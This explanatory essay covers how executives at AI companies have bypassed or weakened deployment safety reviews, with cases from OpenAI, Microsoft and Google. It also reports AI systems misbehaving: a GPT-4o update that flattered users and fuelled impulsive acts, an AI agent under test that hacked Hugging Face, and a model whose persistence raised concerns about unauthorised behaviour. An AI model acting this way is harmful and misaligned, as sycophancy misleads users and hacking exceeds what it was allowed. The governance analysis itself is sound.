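# Informal executive overrides of AI deployment controls, and how governance can resist them

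## What is a deployment gate, and when does overruling it become an informal override?

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour before releasing them to customers. A deployment gate is a review that a model or feature must pass before the company releases it or expands its use. For the most capable models, companies set the rules for these reviews in a published frontier safety framework, which explains how they will test the models and decide what safeguards the models need. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some now also serve as legal documents. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under Californian and European Union law.

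An override is a decision to go ahead despite an objection raised at a gate, or without the review that the gate requires. Executives can have good grounds for one, and some organisations write the power to override into their rules. Informal overrides happen in a phone call or a corridor conversation and leave no record for anyone to challenge. AI companies have had only a few years to learn how to deal with them, while accounting, spaceflight, aviation, banking and drug regulation have had decades.

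### One model's route to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April 2026. According to the model's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, early signs in training pointed to a large jump in ability. So, for the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff broad access. The review checked whether the model might do damage inside the company's own systems. The model passed, and employees began using an early version on 24 February.

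Anthropic's wider risk assessment draws on automated tests, trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and attempts by outside experts to provoke harmful behaviour. Government bodies and other outside groups also tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic's specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. The write-up and comments then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final judgement on how the model changes the company's overall assessment of risk.

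No safeguard brings that risk to zero, so somebody must accept what remains, the residual risk, before release. Anthropic judged the residual risk that Mythos Preview would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used nearly the same words. At OpenAI, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI commits to documenting why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards before it can deploy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in older safety standards: compare the risk with criteria chosen beforehand, reduce it, and compare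 again.

Anthropic then gave a few partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work but did not release it to the general public. It said its scaling policy had not required this restriction. A company's leaders are free to be more cautious than the gate requires, and their decision is an override only if it is less cautious.

A gate can also let a model through with conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This led to a demand for stronger safeguards.

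The person who holds the gate usually works for the company, though companies differ on who may overrule that person. Anthropic relies on one officer. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a four-person governance board made up of its top lawyer, its head of technology risk, and its two most senior responsible AI staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published rules, gave G42 90% for having such a committee, 75% for its protocols for deciding whether to proceed, and zero for naming an owner for each risk. Aviation places more of the decision outside the manufacturer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

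A company can put gates at several points in a model's life, of which public release is the most visible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and each stage can start with a gate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier gate, which would require a developer to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

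Outsiders know least about the middle stage, internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines this as making a system available only to its developer, and found that governance of it appeared to be absent. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues still found far less public information about internal decisions than about releases. Anthropic's 24-hour review suggests some progress since then, though the evidence comes from Anthropic.

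### Four tests for an override

An override is formal if the person making it has the authority to do so, there is a record of it, the record includes the reasons, and the record reaches a person or body that can respond. An override that fails any of these four tests is informal.

Suppose a company plans to launch a coding assistant on Tuesday. Its safety reviewers find that the assistant occasionally deletes files outside the folder it is working in, and they ask for two more weeks. The company's rules let the chief technology officer overrule them, and she does so in a one-page memo that gives her reasons: the fault occurs in one run in 4,000, the first 200 users all keep backups, and a fix will be ready within the month. The memo goes the same day to a board committee that can suspend the launch. This is a formal override, though it may still be a bad decision.

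Suppose that the memo comes from the head of sales, who has promised a customer the Tuesday date. The memo is in writing and the committee has a copy, but the override fails on entitlement because the head of sales has no authority over the review. Or suppose that the chief technology officer makes the decision herself and explains it to the reviewers and the committee's chair by phone. Nobody records her reasons, so by autumn the people she told remember them differently.

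The reasons are missing if the release system records only her name, the date and the word "approved". The committee then knows that she overruled the reviewers but cannot tell whether she had good reasons. The fourth failure, which is easier to overlook, is that she writes the full memo but sends it only to the reviewers, who cannot hold the launch or escalate to anyone who can.

The record needs a reader who can respond, because an explanation alone doesn't make anyone accountable. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction, be possible. A named decision-maker and a good record provide only answerability. The paper calls the name "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

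The tests have a precedent in accounting. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is an American body whose guidance companies use to design internal controls. It distinguishes "management override" from "management intervention". In an override, a manager overrules the prescribed procedure for an illegitimate purpose, such as inflating reported earnings, and usually hides it. In an intervention, a manager departs from the procedure for a legitimate purpose, and generally does so openly or discloses it to the appropriate people.

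COSO therefore sorts by purpose first and treats openness as something that tends to go with it. The four tests keep openness but leave out purpose, mainly because an outsider can check whether a memo exists but can rarely check what an executive wanted. The drawback is that an honest manager who calls the engineers at midnight about an urgent repair and writes nothing down falls into the same category as one who is hiding a failed test.

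A developer can sometimes skip a test without overriding the gate. Anthropic's procedure, for example, allows it to omit laborious studies for models that do not push the frontier of capability, since the results would probably not change the assessment. Omitting them for a model that does push the frontier would mean going ahead without the required review.

### Why anyone should have the power to overrule

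A company could respond to informal overrides by forbidding all overrides. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the rocket launch as a model, in which the launch team polls every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. This rule is attractive when the harm is irreversible and each station knows exactly what it is checking. AI deployment reviews often meet these conditions less fully.

Deployment gates can wrongly approve a model or wrongly block one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that showed failures during limited use by staff, which the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations based on those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

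A missed danger like this one is a reason to give someone the power to stop a deployment. False alarms, which are inevitable under sensible caution, are the reason for a power to go ahead. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A company with such a policy accepts that it will sometimes hold back a harmless model.

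Delay can also do harm. Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws made it dangerous, but also useful to the people who repair them, so Anthropic gave it to defenders first. Withholding it from everyone would have protected systems from misuse of the model but left their existing flaws in place for longer. The conflict is sharper in an emergency. If attackers had found a way around a live model's safeguards and engineers had a fix ready, few people would want the company to wait five days for a full review.

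Often the evidence does not settle the question, and somebody has to decide anyway. Anthropic acknowledged that its conclusion on Mythos Preview involved judgment calls, because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the most objective tests. Ziosi and colleagues found no agreed way to add up risks as different as cyberattacks and the erosion of trust, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model. COSO defends management intervention on similar grounds, arguing that nobody can design a process that anticipates every risk and condition.

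These seem to be good reasons for letting executives overrule a gate. Perhaps only an emergency justifies doing so in secret, and even then the explanation can follow within hours. Banning overrides entirely might also make matters worse, if executives who are sure the reviewers are wrong bypass them instead of signing an override.

### Commercial pressure as a sum

An executive who holds this power must also consider the launch. In an example with invented figures, delaying a release would cost a company $20 million but eliminate a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm. If the accident happened, the company would bear a tenth of the harm, or $500 million, and other people would bear the rest.

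| Invented figures | Company | Society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm from launching on time | 1% of $500 million = $5 million | 1% of $5 billion = $50 million |
| Cheaper choice | Launch | Delay |

Launching leaves the company $15 million better off on average and society as a whole $30 million worse off. Their interests conflict whenever the chance of an accident is between 0.4%, above which society does better to wait, and 4%, above which the company does too. In that range, an executive can estimate the risk honestly, serve the company faithfully and still make the wrong choice for everyone else. At a 1% chance, the company would have to bear more than 40% of the harm before waiting became the better choice for it.

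This calculation leaves out several factors. Damage to the company's reputation, or liability beyond the assumed tenth, would raise the company's share and might close the gap. Possible bankruptcy lowers that share, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A rival about to launch increases the company's loss from delay without increasing society's much. Society's loss from delay should also include what users lose when a useful product arrives late. The executive's own stake may differ from the company's, for example if a bonus depends on the launch date. Nobody knows the true value of the 1% figure, either. Reviewers might estimate 3% and the product team 0.3%, with no accident record to settle the disagreement.

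This is why a gate needs protection even from honest and competent executives, although it is not evidence that executives reason this way. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the general point that decision-makers may know more than the people who depend on them, and may have stronger incentives to proceed than to pause.

### Which overrides become known

In the invented example, 99 launches in 100 end without an accident, and hardly anyone outside the company hears about the override. Real overrides become public mainly through leaks, lawsuits and accident inquiries, which tend to follow a quarrel or a disaster. When an executive rightly overrules a false alarm, nobody has a reason to sue, so the override is less likely to become public. When a gate holds, the launch is delayed and customers may never learn why.

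One exception came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it was delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

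This is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a release at a leading company, but it is the company's own account. The company gave it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of public pressure over safety. Beaumont does not identify who made the decision or say whether anyone argued for launching.

The known cases can therefore show how an override happened and which controls it bypassed, but not what share of overrides end badly. They probably make the average override look more dangerous than it is. They may also understate the number of overrides, because an informal override can leave no document to leak. Counting how often gates stop launches would not fill this gap because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, frequent stops can mean either watchful supervision or poor control earlier in the process. They would rather know how many decisions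 changed after being challenged, but for now only the companies could supply that figure.

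## What happened to the safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up for GPT-4?

Much of the public evidence about overrides at AI companies concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI two years earlier and builds products on its models, so both companies had launches that depended on the board's reviews. The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, who could dismiss the chief executive. Outsiders know how the safety board worked mainly from former directors and employees. Some spoke to reporters, and some testified in spring 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since started a competitor.

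### What needed the safety board's approval

Microsoft (2023) described the review process to the British government shortly before that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its later use in products. Staff wrote papers for the safety board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, covering adversarial testing and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. According to Microsoft, GPT-4 went through this process, and the company later ran its own review of each product.

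Microsoft named the two co-chairs of its internal Responsible AI Council but nobody who sat on the joint safety board. It also didn't give the thresholds or explain what happened if the two companies disagreed. OpenAI's description was also brief. In July 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a group of senators that the safety board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Eight days later two other members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to ask what the threshold was and how the safety board decided. They also requested a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule that veto.

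The answers to those questions help determine whether an override is formal. An outsider who hasn't seen the rules has to guess who was entitled to go ahead without the safety board.

### Three GPT-4 features

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises a 2025 book excerpt by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts. According to the excerpt, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

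The New Yorker published a similar account in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow's summary, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, adds that Toner found out by asking for the documentation, which showed that the most controversial features did not have approval. The two accounts are consistent, but this may be weaker confirmation than it looks, since both reporters could have relied on the same former directors.

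Even if both are accurate, this may not have been an override. If OpenAI held back the other two features until the safety board approved them, the approval process worked and the fault lay in Altman's report to the directors. That would still be serious, because a director who believes that a review is complete has no reason to ask about it. Altman could also have made a mistake, since a busy executive could wrongly believe that all three features under review had been approved when only one had. The papers alone cannot show whether he misinformed the directors on purpose.

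### The test in India

In November 2022 Microsoft began testing a new chatbot for its Bing search engine on members of the public in India. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, users there had already run into the problems that made the chatbot notorious after its launch in February 2023, when Microsoft had to limit conversations to five turns. Semafor noted that month that Microsoft did not at first disclose the test.

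In a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft ran this test without the safety board's approval. He also said that the safety board, after learning of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour, did nothing to stop a wider launch. Kokotajlo had resigned that April and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose equity worth about $1.7 million.

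Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to the British government eight months earlier that the joint process dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4. The companies may have reorganised the safety board in between, but Shaw did not explain the difference in his reported remarks.

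The denial somewhat damaged Kokotajlo's credibility. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said readers hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed. It described the Bing claim as his only specific complaint in the article and said Microsoft had denied it.

Microsoft had changed its account by 8 August 2024, when Warren and Trahan wrote that the company had "initially denied that this secret testing occurred, before reversing course". They were referring to its admission that an early version of GPT-4 was in use in India before the safety approval. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, places the admission after the New Yorker investigation of 2026, which cannot be right if two members of Congress were citing it in 2024. Microsoft may have confirmed it again after the investigation.

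With this admission, the company accepts the central claim, which had been hearsay. The admission does not cover Kokotajlo's statement that the safety board found out and let the launch continue, which is still his own second-hand account.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam, drawing on the New Yorker, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, but also that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from below the leadership. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal excerpt, said an employee told her. Altman had attended the meeting and had not mentioned the test. The press accounts do not establish what he knew that day, so it is unclear whether he was withholding something.

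The safety board was supposed to review the model before members of the public used it, but Microsoft's trial gave some of them access first. The trial had some merit, since releasing a product to a few users first is a normal way to find faults, and it did find some. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, within weeks of the start of the Indian test. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that nobody had told the directors beforehand.

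This complaint concerns the directors' role in the company and shows little about the safety board. ChatGPT ran on an older model than GPT-4. OpenAI presented it as a research preview, and the model may well have fallen below the threshold for joint review. No known rule gave the directors a say over individual products. But directors responsible for overseeing the company's mission could reasonably expect to hear about a public launch, and Toner described this one as part of a longer pattern. Warren and Trahan quote former directors accusing Altman of "withholding information" and misrepresenting events at the company.

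### A model that supposedly needed no review

The evidence for the last episode is stronger because it comes from sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In May 2026 the court in Oakland, California, watched a video of her deposition, according to a Verge article reposted by TechYes (2026). Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

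Murati had checked with Kwon, who was OpenAI's general counsel at the time and would have known the legal department's decision. She then had the model reviewed anyway. Press reports identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

There are reasons to be careful with this testimony. Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Musk's lawyers used her evidence to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and Musk's own company stood to gain. However, lying in a deposition is a crime, and her accusation was narrow. She called her criticism "completely management related" and did not present the model as dangerous. Her broader worry was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted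 in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, a Reuters report.

Her answer is good evidence that the legal department had given no such exemption, but weaker evidence that Altman knew this. He might have misremembered a conversation or taken a lawyer's passing remark as a ruling.

### Which of these were overrides?

The table applies the four tests for a formal override to each episode.

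| Episode | Best public evidence | Authority | Record | Reasons | Reached someone who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 features | Book excerpt and magazine report | Unclear | Papers showing one approval | None known | Yes, after Toner asked |
| Test in India | Microsoft's admission | Doubtful, since one partner acted alone | None known | None known | Only after the test began |
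| Launch of ChatGPT | Toner's interview | Probably, since no known rule required the directors' consent | None known | None known | Only after the launch |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's sworn deposition | No, if Murati is right | None known | A legal exemption that Murati said was untrue | Yes, Murati |

On this evidence, only the test in India was clearly a completed override. Microsoft made a model available to the public there without the review that the joint process required, and this override fails or probably fails every criterion for a formal one. An internal memo could change the findings on whether the override was recorded and whether reasons were given. But the override would be formal only if the memo had reached the safety board in advance, which would contradict Kokotajlo's account of how the board found out.

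The GPT-4 Turbo override was stopped before it happened, but the attempt could easily have passed for a proper decision. If Murati had taken Altman's word, the model would have skipped the review on what looked like legal advice, and anyone who asked later would have been told that the lawyers had cleared it.

An ordinary check stopped it. Altman's claim was about a decision by a particular department, so someone could confirm or deny it, and Murati knew that person and could ask him directly. She was also senior enough to send the model for review despite what the chief executive had told her. She did not have to accuse anyone of lying, and the check would have worked equally well if Altman had made an honest mistake.

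Toner did much the same when she asked for the documents on the three features. She too had a specific claim and a place to check it. McCauley had neither for the test in India, because nobody had told the directors anything they could check. She learned of the test only because an employee chose to mention it.

This check was fragile because it depended on Murati being suspicious, or at least thorough, and there is no sign that any rule required her to call Kwon. A product manager three levels down who heard the same thing from the chief executive might not have called. The check would also have failed if Altman had claimed the power to exempt the model himself, since he would then have been the only person to ask. Murati's call would have been unnecessary if the safety board had been required to accept exemptions only in writing from the lawyer who grants them.

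### Altman's dismissal and return

Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, began to document Altman's conduct. Sutskever's memos later reached the New Yorker, along with others by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. The magazine described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

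On 16 November 2023 the directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but were reluctant to explain further, even inside the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Murati and other executives told the directors the executive team would quit unless they gave their reasons or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. The directors agreed to his return within days, and three of the four who had voted against him lost their seats.

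How much the safety board had to do with Altman's dismissal is disputed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian test as one of the red flags that led to it. The directors had other grievances, including the surprising discovery that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund.

OpenAI responded in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's dismissal. According to the company's summary, quoted by Fortune (2024), the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". OpenAI also ruled out the pace of development, its finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners as causes. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust but did not explain what had caused that loss. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said the directors had unanimously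 concluded that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were the right leaders for OpenAI.

Supporters of Altman can fairly cite this against the claim that the directors removed him because GPT-4 was unsafe. But it does not contradict Toner or Murati, because a director can think a model is safe and still stop trusting a chief executive who misreports which parts of it have passed review. It is hard to tell from outside whether WilmerHale looked into the safety board. The New Yorker found, as Tech Brew noted, that the investigation had not produced a written report, so the public has little beyond the company's summary.

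In a blog post on 11 April 2026, five days after the New Yorker story appeared, Altman acknowledged mistakes that included avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute, according to AI Directory. He had told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". Neither remark establishes what he told Toner about the three features or Murati about the lawyers. OpenAI also responded in general terms to Kokotajlo and his fellow critics in 2024. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", and pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns.

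OpenAI placed critical safety decisions under a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, according to its *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). But by spring 2025 Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati, who had noticed gaps between what Altman said and what the safety board had decided, had all left.

### What the trial decided

Musk's lawsuit, filed in 2024, accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The safety board came up because the case turned partly on whether Altman was trustworthy. Toner and McCauley testified about their decision to dismiss Altman, and the court saw Murati's deposition. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported OpenAI's argument that Musk was mainly trying to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers also got a former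 employee, Campbell, to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That may help OpenAI in a comparison with Musk, but it doesn't show whether Altman tried to skip a review.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the jury did not rule on their merits, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had misled colleagues about the safety board. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported, but a successful appeal would only revive a dispute about OpenAI's charitable purpose. No court has had to decide whether Murati or Altman was right about what the lawyers said.

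## How can a safety review be defeated without anyone overruling it?

Microsoft's test in India bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, and Altman's statement about GPT-4 Turbo would have had the same effect if Murati had believed it. A review can also take place on schedule and fail to affect the launch, without anyone having to overrule the reviewers. A manager might edit their finding before it reaches the people who decide, or the company might change the rule that a model was about to break.

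Six cases at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2023 and 2026 show six ways this can happen. The evidence ranges from anonymous sources to a company's admission of a mistake. Some of the decisions had respectable arguments behind them, so not all of them amount to misconduct.

### An edited risk assessment at Google

Google had a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made the company more willing to take risks, and its leaders had declared a "code red" by December. That month, Jen Gennai told Google's responsible innovation group that it might have to compromise to speed up releases, according to an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation that also appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Gennai led the group, whose job was to uphold Google's AI principles. Google scored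 products on their readiness in several categories. She said child safety would still require 100%, but "80, 85 percent" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

According to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report republished in India by Communications Today, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told research and safety executives that the chief executive was pushing hard for a release. Gennai attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she quoted Walker as asking for the executives' concerns and then saying, "Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

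In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard, Google's new chatbot. They believed it was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

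Gennai disputes this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' job to say whether Google should proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that she had sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had kept the launch limited because of the internal debates. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president testifying at an antitrust trial in November 2023, also rejected a government lawyer's suggestion that the company had rushed Bard out. That exchange was about speed, so it is only weak evidence of what happened to the document.

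The two sides agree that Gennai changed the evaluation but disagree about how her changes affected it. Her position has some merit. Many organisations separate the people who measure a risk from those who decide whether to accept it, because the second group also has to weigh the benefits. On that view, a recommendation to block did not belong in the evaluation.

The senior leaders may then have made their decision without knowing that the two people assigned to examine Bard wanted to stop it. If they had read the objection, they might have launched anyway, but they would have been knowingly overruling it, and somebody could have asked them why. They may have heard about the recommendation some other way, since dissent at Google was not secret. In February, one employee's message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch reached nearly 7,000 colleagues.

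As head of the group, Gennai was probably entitled to revise its work. A company can allow this and still protect the reviewers' finding by keeping their signed original with the file and having their manager add a note of disagreement. A more basic weakness was that Google's ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, according to two employees who spoke to Bloomberg, except for those of research papers, cloud products and sensitive areas such as biometrics.

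### One week to test GPT-4o

A company can weaken a safety review by leaving too little time for it, without disagreeing with the reviewers. In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders had chosen a date in May to launch GPT-4o. The launch was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing catastrophic risks. Three people told the Washington Post (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests. The testers fitted them into a single week, although employees complained. OpenAI had already invited staff to a party to celebrate the launch.

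"We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. But a representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed".

He had anticipated the problem, and in April he and the company's leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

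The launch party is fairly weak evidence, though people tend to remember it. Companies plan launches in advance, and the employees who complained expected the model to pass. The fallback plan seems more important, and it counts in OpenAI's favour. If the model had failed its tests, the company could still have launched a weaker one on time, which must have made it easier for leaders to accept a bad result.

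A fallback doesn't help if a hurried test misses the problem. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one in every 1,000 test conversations. A team that runs 3,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing the problem. With a fifth of the time, the team might run only 600, and its chance would fall to 45%. If the team sees nothing, it will report a clean result in either case, and an executive who reads only the result won't know whether it came from the longer or the shorter test.

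These numbers are invented. OpenAI's representative said the team finished its tests. The time pressure at OpenAI may have affected the analysis more than the testing, since the Safety Advisory Group had to form a view quickly. None of the people the Post quoted said the tests had missed a danger. The Post also didn't report any minimum testing time in the framework, so OpenAI may have followed its written rules throughout.

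Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The preparedness team's representative said the team had concluded "Let's not do it again", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

### When users like what the testers distrust

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a detailed account of what had gone wrong that is unusually frank about the decision to launch.

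Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, and experienced staff talked to the model to see how it felt to use, which the company called "vibe checks". It then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Only some of these checks could block a launch, and those mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

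The automated results for this update looked good, and the users who tried it liked it. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its deployment process did not test for it. The testers' impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update, and OpenAI chose to launch.

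"Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," OpenAI wrote. By Sunday 27 April, the model was clearly misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable, although it suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem. The trial with users also counted thumbs up and thumbs down. A model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings from them, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting this fault. The expert testers used a different standard, so their unease, though vague, was more useful evidence than another favourable rating would have been.

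It would be unfair to expect the company to act on every bad feeling its testers have. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, and it didn't report in its account how often testers had similar qualms about updates that turned out well. If they had qualms every time, ignoring them in April would have been a reasonable mistake.

OpenAI describes the decision as the company's and does not name who made it. It is also doubtful that anyone overruled a gate, because testers could comment on a launch but could not block it. OpenAI has since committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user trials look good. Executives who made the same choice under that rule would be overriding a gate and would need to justify doing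 so.

### A question about monitoring, an answer about the schedule

Sometimes an employee sees a danger that the formal review does not cover and writes to an executive about it. Two OpenAI employees did this some months before the summer of 2026, according to a New York Times report that Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). They wrote that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that an AI agent it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Office of Rep. Casar, *Oversight letter to OpenAI*). The Times also reported attacks on other organisations.

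The headline is slightly misleading, because executives did answer the emails. The employees had asked about monitoring, and the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security protocols followed.

Journalists saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollection alone. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) relayed more of the Times report in Chinese, including OpenAI's response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety work faster. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security,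 made most of the everyday decisions about security, though that does not establish that either of them answered these emails.

An executive can in effect accept a risk without saying so, by writing that the tests need to stay on schedule. Unlike writing "I have read this and accept the risk", this leaves no explicit decision for other people to challenge. The executive can later say, perhaps honestly, that nobody ever asked for a control to be waived. The employees must then either drop the matter or go over the executive's head.

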